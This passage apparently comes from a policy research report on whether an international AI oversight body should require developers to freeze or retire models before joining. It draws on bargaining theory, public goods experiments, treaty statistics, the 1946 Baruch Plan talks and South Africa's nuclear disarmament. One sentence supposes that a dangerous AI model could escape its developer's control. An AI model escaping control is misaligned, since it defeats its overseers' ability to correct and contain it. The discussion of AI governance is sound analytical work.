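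Splitting also fails if the developers cannot divide the capability. They can fill the early steps with minor matters, but cheating at the last step still gains the whole 12 and loses only 10, so a developer does better by cheating. The steps don't have to be equal; with these numbers, the bargain holds as long as each one contains less than two-thirds of the capability. Whether AI capabilities can be divided this way is a technical question.

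Powell argues that the underlying obstacle is commitment rather than indivisibility. Two states could settle an indivisible dispute by drawing lots, with odds that matched their chances in a war, and both would prefer this to fighting. They don't draw lots because the loser of the draw could refuse to hand over the prize. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties money but only works if it is binding.

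This is encouraging for companies under one government, because the government can make an exchange binding. In the example, a fine of more than 2 for cheating would make the single exchange work, even if the developers could not divide the capability. States cannot rely on such a fine, so they depend much more on their ability to split the bargain.

### When inspection helps the inspector too much

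So far, the example has assumed that everyone sees cheating as soon as it happens. A developer that cheats undetected at the last of the four steps keeps both its 4 from membership and its gain of 3. That total of 7 exceeds the 5.5 it would get by being honest. To deter it, inspectors need more than a 37.5 percent chance of catching it. With only two steps, they would need more than a 75 percent chance. Smaller steps therefore also lower the detection rate that inspectors need.

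A developer could remove the doubt by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom do this when both sides would save so much money by not arming. In their model, one state might arm and another wants to make sure it doesn't. The first state can stay closed, which leaves its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or it can open up to inspection. If inspection revealed only whether the first state was cheating, the two could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

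Inspectors also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, and then the states arm or fight even though both would be better off under a deal.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspectors could therefore never reassure the outside world that the programmes had ended for good, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain likewise resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit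 large warships, because spies could count those without inspections.

The conflict between transparency and security is worst when a capability is small, quick to build, easy to mistake for something civilian, or close to other secrets. For these reasons, Coe and Vaynman expect states to have more trouble limiting cyber weapons than warships. Large data centres should cause less trouble than the code and weights inside them, because outsiders can find a building without learning how to train the model it holds. Civilian uses create a separate difficulty because states want to restrain military competition without losing a technology's peaceful benefits, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*.

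Complete bans require closer inspection than caps. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any. The same reasoning suggests that an oversight body would need more intrusive inspection to confirm that members had retired a type of model than to confirm that they were using it within limits. It is less certain that a freeze would need less intrusive inspection than retirement. If the next model would be far better than existing ones, a secret training run could matter as much as a secret copy of a retired model.

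### What an early sacrifice proves

Supporters of entry conditions say that an early sacrifice screens out actors that intend to cheat. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give reasons to doubt this for some sacrifices. They ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use an overwhelming lead in AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack pre-emptively. Although they are not writing about membership of an oversight body, a developer that wants others to trust it as a member has a similar problem on a smaller scale.

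Patell and Guest describe four kinds of costly signal, using a classification from earlier work by Quek. They add "foreclosure guarantees", which remove an option altogether. The AI examples in the table apply their categories to entry into an oversight body.

| Kind of signal | How it works | Example at entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The actor pays later, but only if it breaks its word | A public promise not to use a model |
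| Sunk cost | The actor pays now, whatever it does later | Progress already lost to a freeze |
| Installment cost | The actor pays later, whatever it does | Future fees for inspectors that it cannot avoid |
| Reducible cost | The actor pays now and recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its word | Chips that a third party returns after good conduct |
| Foreclosure guarantee | The actor can no longer do what others fear | Deletion of every copy of a model, until it can train another |

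A freeze is mostly a sunk cost. The developer loses progress it cannot recover, but it can usually resume training at any time. Future months of a freeze count as an installment cost only if the developer cannot end the freeze early. Retirement combines several kinds of signal. The developer immediately loses the use of its model, which is a sunk cost. If it later breaks its word, it must pay to train a replacement, which ties its hands, and it cannot use the capability until the replacement is ready. Retirement guarantees nothing if the developer secretly kept a copy.

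This distinction affects the case for preconditions because Patell and Guest find that sunk costs fail to separate restrained states from aggressive ones. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted because it plans to exploit that trust, so it will accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. Installment costs have the same weakness. Similarly, a developer that gives up six months of progress proves little about what it will do afterward. A sacrifice is better at separating trustworthy developers from the rest if it removes something a developer would need to cheat. Surrendering chips does this most clearly, followed by a deletion that others can confirm.

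A strict penalty for members who break the rules could also screen applicants, without requiring them to give up anything before entry. In one version of Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state prefers immediate conflict both to leaving its advantage unused and to facing the penalty for breaking its word, so it doesn't pretend to be peaceful. Similarly, an AI developer would stay out if it considered both obeying the rules and being penalized for breaking them worse than exclusion.

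Patell and Guest identify two problems that affect all four kinds of costly signal. The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a state that AI has made far richer or stronger. The type shift problem is that intentions change, either because new people take charge or because the same people change their aims once they have more power. A company can likewise get a new chief executive or owner. A sacrifice at entry may be good evidence of the intentions of the people who made it, but it is much weaker evidence of their successors' intentions.

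Reducible costs partly address this because the actor still has something at stake. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. They admit that an aggressive state might take the chips back by force, and they think the United States is very unlikely to accept this today. The idea seems more practical for companies, which could deposit money or chips under a contract that courts would enforce.

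They are somewhat more hopeful when rivals are uncertain about American power and intentions. A modest signal might persuade a rival not to attack, even if it could not fully reassure it. The same may apply to an oversight body, since existing members need only enough confidence in an applicant to prefer having it inside, not proof.

### Pledging to stop if others stop

A developer can avoid going first by promising to stop if its rivals stop too, so that no one risks retiring capabilities alone. The draft superintelligence treaty is similar, since its training limit starts only when the treaty takes effect.

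In Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), states that want to cooperate first bargain over the terms and then have to enforce them. Fearon models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. A player who expects many more rounds may still cooperate, because the other player can respond to cheating by refusing to cooperate later.

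A conditional pledge therefore works only if both sides prefer a joint halt to a race, can discover cheating quickly, and can respond before the cheater has gained too much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a joint halt is worth 1 a month to each developer, racing alone is worth 3, and racing together is worth nothing. If both expect the halt to last a year, a developer that keeps the pledge gets 12. One that cheats gets 9 if the other discovers it and starts racing too after three months, but 15 if that takes five months. The pledge holds only if cheating is discovered within four months, or within two if both expect the halt to last only six months.

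These conditions suit a freeze better than retirement. A developer that has only stopped training can resume if others cheat, while one that has deleted its models and given up its chips has little left to threaten with. A freeze is poor evidence of good intentions because it is easy to reverse, but that also makes a conditional pledge more credible.

Conditional pledges can also be empty. A developer that expects its rivals to refuse can get good publicity by offering to stop, without having to do it. The offer is more credible if it sets a date, defines what counts as stopping and names who will check, so that a rival could accept it. Fearon argues that a long future can hinder cooperation, contrary to the usual view. It makes an agreement easier to enforce, because both sides have more to lose by cheating, but harder to reach, because the terms are worth arguing over for longer. A short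 pledge may therefore be easier to agree on, though harder to enforce.

The parties could make the response to cheating automatic. Patell and Guest describe such a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party reported a significant breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. In an AI pledge, a reported breach could likewise release the other developers from their freeze unless the members voted to continue it. A cheater could not then delay the response by blocking a vote, but a false alarm could restart the race.

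### What the models leave out

Most of these models have only two actors. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm, but they do not extend the model to a third. Patell and Guest leave agreements among several countries to future research. If five developers each promise to stop only when all the others do, the least willing one decides for everybody. If the other four stop anyway, it can keep advancing its capabilities. Each member may also leave the burden of punishing a cheat to the others.

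A country's rivals may not distinguish its companies from its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. An American company that retired a model might therefore affect the balance of power between the two countries, and its government might object. Powell shows that a governing faction may choose a war that leaves its country worse off if victory would help the faction stay in power. Executives could similarly keep a model that their company would do better to retire if they would lose their jobs by giving it up.

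Another assumption in the bargaining models is that a capability's owner wants to keep it. But a dangerous AI model could harm the developer that owns it, for example by escaping its control. A developer that took this risk seriously might gain by retiring the model even if no rival did the same. The commitment problem would then largely disappear for that developer, though rivals that judged the danger differently would still face it.

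Capability growth during the talks may be the most important omission for AI. Powell's model includes rising power, but both sides know in advance how fast it will rise. In the four-step example, the prize for cheating stayed at 3. If it grew by half between steps while everything else stayed the same, it would reach about 10 at the last step, where a developer that cheats forfeits only 5.5. Both developers would expect that step to fail, so the earlier steps would fail too. They could take the steps faster, but inspectors need time to check each one. They could instead both freeze the capability when they join, so that the prize stopped growing while they retired the capability in stages.

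## Laboratory experiments and treaty statistics on demanding entry conditions

A demanding entry condition might select members who would have cooperated anyway, change how members behave after joining, or just make the group smaller. Experiments can often separate these effects, but treaty records can reflect all of them at once.

Most of the experiments use a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among the players, including those who gave nothing. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns most by keeping their own money and sharing in what the others give, which researchers call free-riding. For AI, giving to the pot corresponds to accepting a limit, and the pot corresponds to the resulting safety, which everyone shares.

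### Paying to join

Some religious groups and student fraternities demand sacrifices that benefit nobody, such as hazing. In *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (2013), Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues tested whether such demands help a group even when its members share no beliefs. In their main experiment, 120 students at George Mason University in the United States played in groups of four, and each player had ten tokens. In the ordinary game, a token was worth 1 experimental dollar to a player who kept it, or 0.40 to each of the four players if it went into a shared pot.

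In the sacrifice version, players first chose a lower value for the tokens they kept, from 0.95 down to 0.55. The researchers put the four players who chose the smallest sacrifices into one group, the next four into another, and so on. Each group then used the average of its members' chosen values. Nobody received the sacrificed money, and keeping every token was still the most profitable choice in every group.

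More than half of the players chose the smallest sacrifice available. Players who ended up in groups with a larger sacrifice gave much more to the pot. Among students who had already played the ordinary game, those in the larger-sacrifice groups gave 3.75 tokens on average, compared with 1.34 in the other groups. Among students who started with the sacrifice version, the averages were 4.89 and 2.50.

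Selection explains part of this gap, because the sacrifice requirement screened out most free-riders, though not all. The researchers asked each player how much they would give at every possible average contribution by the others, and counted those who would always give nothing as free-riders. About a quarter of the players were free-riders, and only about one in six of them chose a sacrifice group, compared with 42 to 59 percent of players of the other types.

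The sacrifice also made keeping tokens out of the pot less profitable for as long as the game lasted. A player who moved a token into the pot got back 0.40, so the net loss was 0.55 when the token's private value was 0.95, but only 0.25 when it was 0.65. Surrendering chips would have a similar effect on an AI developer because, until it replaced the chips, it could gain less by cheating.

Members of the sacrifice groups also earned slightly more on average, despite the money they threw away. The difference was statistically clear only in the second sacrifice round, and their earnings were riskier.

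Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, used a plain fee instead. In their experiment, 372 Czech students played five rounds in groups of four, with 40 crowns a round. Each student could join a group whose members gave up part of their money before every round to show commitment, or a group whose members gave up nothing. The fee was 15 percent for some students and 2.5 percent for others. It did not make free-riding less profitable, so it could work only by attracting different people or by making members trust each other more.

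The 15 percent fee sorted cooperative players into the paying group more effectively than the 2.5 percent fee, and those players gave a larger share of what they had left. But the players who paid 2.5 percent earned the most. A stricter entry condition can therefore screen members better and still leave them worse off, because meeting it uses up the gains. An AI company that deletes a model faces the same problem if the model also had many harmless and valuable uses.

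Like Patell and Guest, Lang and colleagues accept that a free-rider will pay any fee it can recover by exploiting the others. They suggest that fees work best when members deal with each other many times. A student who free-rides for one round gains a few crowns, and the others may then stop contributing, but a state or company might need to deceive its rivals about advanced AI only once.

### When outsiders share the benefits

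The sacrifice groups had a great advantage over an AI oversight body because outsiders could not affect them. Each group had its own pot, so members lost nothing by keeping free-riders out. But an AI accident at a company outside the body could harm everyone, and the company would benefit from its rivals' restraint without restraining itself.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied a situation closer to this. Players first decided whether they were willing to join an institution that punishes members who fail to contribute. The willing players then learned how many they were and voted on whether to form the institution. Kosfeld and colleagues found that players formed such institutions and that cooperation rose as a result, though some groups failed to form one.

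Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, largely replicated this with groups of four and then tried larger groups. In their version, any institution that forms makes its members contribute fully, as a sufficient punishment would. Each player starts a round with 10 points, and membership costs 1 point. The table applies their payoff rules to a group of four, assuming outsiders contribute nothing.

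| Members out of four | Points for each member | Points for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| Two | 11 | 22 |
| Three | 17 | 28 |
| Four | 23 | – |

Three willing players would each gain 7 points by going ahead without the fourth, but they did so only 44 percent of the time. About a fifth of players always voted against an institution that left someone out, although nearly all of them voted in favour when everyone had joined. Detemple and Kosfeld attribute this to a dislike of earning less than the outsider. An AI company would have a more practical reason to vote the same way, because a rival that earns 28 points to the company's 17 can use the difference to overtake it.

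The vote had to be unanimous, so a single objector could block the institution. Players in large groups were no more likely to object, but a large group was more likely to contain at least one objector.

| Players in the group | Groups with at least one constant objector | Rounds in which an institution formed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 39% |
| 8 | 77% | 15% |
| 12 | 90% | 11% |

Refusing to go ahead put some pressure on the holdouts. When three willing players in a group of four failed to reach an agreement, the fourth joined in the next round 45 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a holdout in larger groups. A promise to stop only if everyone else stops therefore seems more likely to work for the three companies planning the Standards Authority than for the sixteen signatories of the Paris Call. A larger body would do better to let willing members start without the rest,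 provided they can bear the disadvantage.

In these experiments, nobody gives anything up until the institution has formed, as with a freeze that begins on a common date. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined a coalition whose members had to do whatever was best for the coalition as a whole. Opponents of strict entry conditions would expect this, but they would not expect easier terms to fail to attract more members, as they did.

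### Small steps and equal terms

Bargaining theory suggests that two sides can complete a risky exchange by dividing it into steps. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this with 256 participants at Renmin University in Beijing. In each round, each group member contributed either a set amount or nothing, and the group succeeded only if everyone contributed. Some groups faced a high stake from the start, some began with a low stake that later jumped to the high one, and the rest began with a low stake that rose gradually.

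Groups whose stakes rose gradually coordinated best once the stakes were high. Ye and colleagues attribute this to learning, since each small success gives players more reason to expect the others to contribute next time. Groups that jumped from low to high stakes did worse, so a low start was not enough. An AI body that began with information-sharing and then suddenly asked members to delete their best models might have the same problem.

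However, players in this game have no incentive to cheat if they expect the others to contribute, because one refusal makes the whole group fail. Two AI developers are in a similar position if each wants to retire a dangerous model but doubts the other's intentions. If one would rather keep its model while the other deletes its own, gradual steps can still help, but only under the stricter conditions set out in bargaining theory.

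A body must also decide whether to give every applicant the same terms. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared three ways of negotiating. In the first, each player committed to an individual contribution, as countries do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In the second, players negotiated a complex set of common commitments, as in the earlier Kyoto Protocol. In the third, they negotiated a single minimum contribution that applied to everyone. According to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, a later study that builds on this one, four players with unequal positions bargained over a computer network, and the resulting contract was binding.

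The single minimum for all players led to substantially more cooperation than either alternative. A player who argues for a higher common minimum pays more but gets higher contributions from everyone else in return, while a player who only offers a larger contribution pays more without binding anyone else. This favours a uniform freeze over entry terms that the body negotiates separately with each developer. But the experimenters enforced the contracts, and nobody could enforce such a contract on the United States and China.

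Students are a poor guide to how trustworthy governments or AI companies are. Those in the sacrifice experiment earned about $23 for two and a half hours, so trusting the wrong person cost them very little. None of them could ruin the others or grow much stronger while the group was deciding. The numerical results of these experiments therefore shouldn't be applied to AI. Some of the mechanisms are more likely to apply because they don't depend on the size of the stakes. Vetoes block agreement more often when more players hold them, and a sacrifice that makes cheating less profitable works differently from one that only imposes a loss.

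### Telling good members from changed members

Statistics on real treaties avoid the problem of small stakes, but they are prone to selection bias. Suppose five careful AI developers each have one serious accident a year, and five careless ones each have three. An oversight body requires applicants to delete their riskiest model. Only the careful developers join, and since they hardly used those models, they still have one accident a year each. Someone who compared members with outsiders would conclude that membership prevents two accidents a year per developer, although it has prevented none.

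Selection can also hide a benefit of membership. If governments pushed only the careless developers into the body, and membership cut their accidents from three a year to two, the members would still look worse than the careful developers outside.

Political scientists have debated this problem using a rule of the International Monetary Fund. Countries that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Beth Simmons (2000) found that countries that had accepted the article imposed fewer restrictions, and took this as evidence that the promise kept them from imposing more. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the countries that accepted it were already different, partly in ways that researchers cannot observe directly, such as political will. After correcting for this, she found that the promise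 itself had little effect.

The IMF's practice makes her explanation plausible. Since 1960 it had asked countries to remove their restrictions, as far as possible, before they accepted the article. This was close to a retire-first rule, and it would have produced a group of compliant members even if accepting the article had no effect on their later behavior. Removing restrictions was also easy to reverse, since a government can bring back payment restrictions much faster than a developer can retrain a model.

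Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not rule out an effect on conduct. They also criticised von Stein's method for relying on strong statistical assumptions. When they compared countries that were otherwise alike, they found an effect close to the one Simmons had first reported. Researchers studying the same treaty reached opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions. Neither result is firm enough to apply to AI, where there would be far fewer members to compare.

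Research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty is equally mixed. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu summarized 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six linked it to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In their own study, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for why states join and concluded that the treaty had helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

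CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* examines whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect. There is good reason to doubt that they can, because almost every country has joined, which leaves few outsiders to compare with members, and only a small number of countries have ever tried to build a bomb. The article reports that supporters of the treaty point out that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. But India, Israel and Pakistan, which did build them, never joined. This pattern is what one would expect if a strict entry condition mainly separated states that were willing to forgo nuclear weapons from those that weren't.

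For an investor choosing which countries to trust, sorting may be enough, but an AI body also has to reduce the danger.

### Conditions that changed applicants

The best statistical and historical support for preconditions comes from Europe after the Cold War. Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, examined policy towards ethnic minorities in Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia during the 1990s. European organisations wanted these governments to treat minorities better, and sometimes made membership depend on it and sometimes relied on advice and persuasion. Because the same governments faced both approaches, Kelley could compare them without assuming that the countries were alike.

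She found that membership conditions motivated most of the changes, while persuasion often shaped their content. Persuasion alone usually failed when domestic opposition was strong. In *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* (2005), Schimmelfennig reached a similar conclusion about countries in the region that had violated democratic and human rights norms. He argues that the entry conditions of the European Union and NATO were necessary for long-term compliance, and that success depended on whether the benefits outweighed the political drawbacks at home.

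In these cases governments changed their conduct before they were admitted, as supporters of a retire-first rule hope AI developers would. But the conditions had advantages that an AI body might lack. Membership was very valuable because it brought access to a rich market or protection against Russia. The European Union could wait, since it lost little while Latvia stayed outside. Monitors could also check the most important changes by reading the new laws, whereas they cannot confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

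An AI body that excludes the leading developer loses much of its purpose, so the leader can bargain over the terms in a way that Latvia could not. The European evidence applies better to developers and states that are behind and need something from the members, such as advanced chips or access to customers. It therefore supports strict conditions for latecomers more than for founders, even though the founders probably have the most dangerous models.

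### A small strict body or a broad lenient one

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that states can start with a few committed members and admit the others later, which may ease the choice between a few members under strict rules and many under loose ones. They support this with the history of the European Union and of twenty environmental agreements.

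The order in which states join can affect how strict the rules are, as an invented example shows. Five states prefer strictness levels of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and they decide by majority vote. If all five found the body together, they settle on 6, the middle preference. If only the three strictest found it, they settle on 8. They can then admit the state that prefers 4 without any change to the rules, because only two of the four members want looser rules and they need three votes. Once the fifth state joins, three of the five want looser rules and can lower the level to 6. The founders can prevent this by requiring four votes for any change.

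Voting rules can also work against the founders. Members of the World Trade Organization usually decide by consensus, so each newcomer may be able to block stricter rules later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of that organisation and its predecessor, points out that a body could start with no trade-off between more members and deeper cooperation but develop one as it grows. An AI body would probably have to tighten its limits as algorithms improved, so newcomers' vetoes would do it more harm than they would a body whose rules could stay the same.

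The cases that Downs and colleagues use are also open to selection bias. States that already agree with each other may find it easier both to start a small club and to adopt demanding rules, in which case the order of admission would explain less of the result. The strategy also assumes that the founders can make progress while others stay out, which for AI depends on how much of the danger comes from developers outside the body.

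As an invented example, suppose five developers account for 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent of the total risk. Suppose also that strict rules would cut a member's risk by 80 percent, that lenient rules would cut it by 30 percent, and that outsiders don't become more reckless in response.

| Body | Share of total risk held by members | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, all five join | 100% | 30% |
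| Strict, the two riskiest stay out | 35% | 28% |
| Strict, only the riskiest stays out | 60% | 48% |
| Strict, only the riskiest joins | 40% | 32% |

A strict body does better than a lenient one here once its members hold more than 37.5 percent of the risk. It can reach that threshold without every developer, but it needs at least one of the two riskiest. The number of members is therefore a misleading measure of success, since three members could achieve less than one. If strict entry terms drive away the riskiest developers, a small strict body may do worse than a broad lenient one, even if all its members behave well.

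Timing makes gradual expansion harder for AI than it was for Europe. The European Economic Community began with six members in 1958 and first admitted others in 1973, and the countries outside did not become more dangerous to its members in that time. The leading American AI companies are so evenly matched that one that stayed out could overtake a founder that had frozen its capabilities within a year. The founders could start small only if they had a way to hold outsiders back in the meantime, such as a rule that advanced chips be sold only to members.

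## Arms control bodies that required weapons to be given up before entry

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, a new United Nations commission of twelve countries was trying to agree on how to control them. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that his country give up its bombs once an international control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that members ban and destroy the bombs first. Baruch's proposal was a join-then-retire rule and Gromyko's was close to a retire-first rule, and each government stood to gain from the order it proposed.

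### The dispute of 1946

Baruch wanted an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share all its know-how once the control system was in effective operation, with punishments for violators. The United States did not offer to freeze or retire its arsenal before then.

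Baruch gave two reasons. States had tried simply renouncing weapons before, and he thought nobody would trust that method again without guarantees. He also worried about what is now called breakout time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own territory might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect violators.

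Gromyko's draft gave members three months to destroy their weapon stocks and six months to pass laws punishing violations, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). The draft would have kept the veto, and its first deadline applied only to the United States because no other country had any stocks.

He defended this order in a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He argued that a full control system would take a long time to negotiate even if the talks went well, so making the ban wait for one would postpone it indefinitely. Negotiators could sign the ban at once and continue working on inspection afterwards, with more trust between them. He also complained that the United States was still making bombs and using them to pressure other countries. People who want AI developers to stop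 training before they negotiate have a similar worry.

Gromyko's plan was weak on enforcement. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, noted that thirty countries had signed a 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, yet all the major powers had continued their research and held large stocks. In December the commission's draft findings (Wilson Center, 1946) concluded that a ban alone could not protect the countries that obeyed it. Gromyko replied that only cooperation, not inspection, could guarantee peace, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. He was right that inspection is never perfect, but that is a poor reason for a country to disarm without any.

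### What each side feared

Any staged plan favours one side in its early stages. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of what these talks can teach about AI, that Baruch's plan contained a "hidden U.S. veto". The speech called for a worldwide survey of uranium deposits as one of the Authority's first tasks. This would have told the Americans about Soviet deposits, which they knew little about. They could then have abandoned the plan and kept their bombs.

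Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

The Soviet government also feared that inspectors' findings would help the United States plan an attack on Soviet nuclear sites, an example of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A Soviet physicist advising the delegation expected that any international authority would in practice be American.

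The United States was rapidly demobilising its army and saw the bomb as its answer to Soviet troops in Europe, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. It also feared that talks might reveal how weak its deterrent was, since it had only 13 bombs even at the end of 1947, and that any technical information it shared could speed up the Soviet programme.

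The American sacrifice would have been easier to reverse than the Soviet one. If the United States had destroyed its bombs under Gromyko's plan and the deal had then collapsed, it would still have had the plants and scientists to build more. The Soviet Union could not have made the location of its mines secret again. An AI developer that lets inspectors study its training methods takes a risk similar to the Soviet Union's, even if it can resume training whenever it likes.

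An official American report that preceded Baruch's speech proposed spreading the Authority's plants among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Baruch kept the idea. But the existing plants were in the United States, so this balance would have come only after the Authority had built others elsewhere. Until then, the Soviet Union would have been most exposed to a collapse.

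### Why the talks failed

The two sides moved somewhat closer on inspection during the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's papers, describes how Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals. Stalin approved this in November. On 31 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

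A better sequence probably would not have saved the agreement, because neither government seems to have wanted one enough. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the talks to fail, and that by mid-1946 the American administration was continuing them only for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

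The episode is therefore a poor test of either entry rule, but it shows how hard it is for a country with a monopoly and a country without one to agree on who moves first. Zaidi and Dafoe think a balanced bargain would have been easier if the two countries had been roughly equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. American and Chinese AI developers are much closer in capability than the two powers were in 1946, so a simultaneous freeze would burden them more equally.

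Other differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies develop most AI, that it is already in use throughout the economy, and that outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missiles more easily than AI development. They add that a larger nuclear arsenal adds little advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack, but nobody can yet see such a limit for AI. A government that expects every further advance to matter has more reason to refuse a freeze.

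### South Africa disarms in secret

South Africa did what Gromyko had asked of the United States. It built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, dismantled them with no foreign inspectors present, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, writes that no other country had done this. The dates below come from his account and from *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the main report by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that treaty members use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

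| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | The government decides to stop making nuclear weapons |
| February 1990 | It closes the plant that enriched uranium for them, and President F. W. de Klerk orders the dismantling in writing |
| July 1990 | Technicians begin to take the devices apart |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the treaty |
| 5–6 September 1991 | The last uranium from the weapons returns to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation |
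| 16 September 1991 | The agreement that allows IAEA inspections takes effect |
| November 1991 | The first inspectors arrive |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament that the weapons had existed |

De Klerk told parliament that South Africa had fully dismantled the weapons before it joined the treaty. According to Stumpf's own dates, the last of the bomb uranium was still being returned eight weeks after the country joined. This made no practical difference because the uranium arrived before inspections began, but no outsider could have corrected the record at the time.

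For the first 20 months of its membership, South Africa said nothing about the weapons. Stumpf argues that it had no duty to, because the treaty's obligations begin on the date of accession and the inspectors' instructions covered only nuclear material and facilities, not programmes that had already ended. In September 1992 the inspectors reported that they had found no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. This was fair with respect to the uranium, which was back in civilian hands and had been declared. But their first full report did not mention that South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them. The inspectors had noticed only small discrepancies in the figures for two enrichment plants.

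### What inspectors could and couldn't reconstruct

De Klerk's announcement gave the IAEA a job it had never been asked to do, verifying the dismantling of nuclear explosives, according to *South Africa* (2023). In *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995), IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos recall that the news made an already complicated assignment harder.

The inspectors first went through thousands of operating records from the uranium enrichment plant to estimate how much weapons material it could have made. Their estimate agreed with what South Africa had declared. They then traced shipments between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the devices. Officials had kept some broken components, so the inspectors could also check the components' identification numbers against the log books in which engineers had recorded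 how they built each weapon.

By 23 March 1993, the day before the announcement, the government had destroyed most of the classified documents. South African History Online puts the number at about 12,000 and reports that one motive was to stop a future government from rebuilding the weapons. Records for the weapons uranium were detailed enough for the inspectors to match them with the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts. For the other parts, technicians had kept only short handwritten lists. These covered the deliverable weapons but not the experimental models or the first device, which the government had held ready for a demonstration test. No one had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme.

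The IAEA sent 22 missions to South Africa in less than two years and carried out more than 150 inspections at individual sites. By then it had still not explained the figures for the second enrichment plant, which made fuel for power stations. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that this work continued after the IAEA had reported on the weapons. South African officials took inspectors to every site they asked to see. With a less cooperative government, the same gaps in the records could have made a confident conclusion impossible.

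The inspectors could also compare the uranium they found in storage with the most the enrichment plant could have produced. A deleted model leaves no comparable quantity to measure, and a thousand hidden copies require no more training compute than one. AI inspectors who arrived after a deletion would therefore start from a worse position than the IAEA did.

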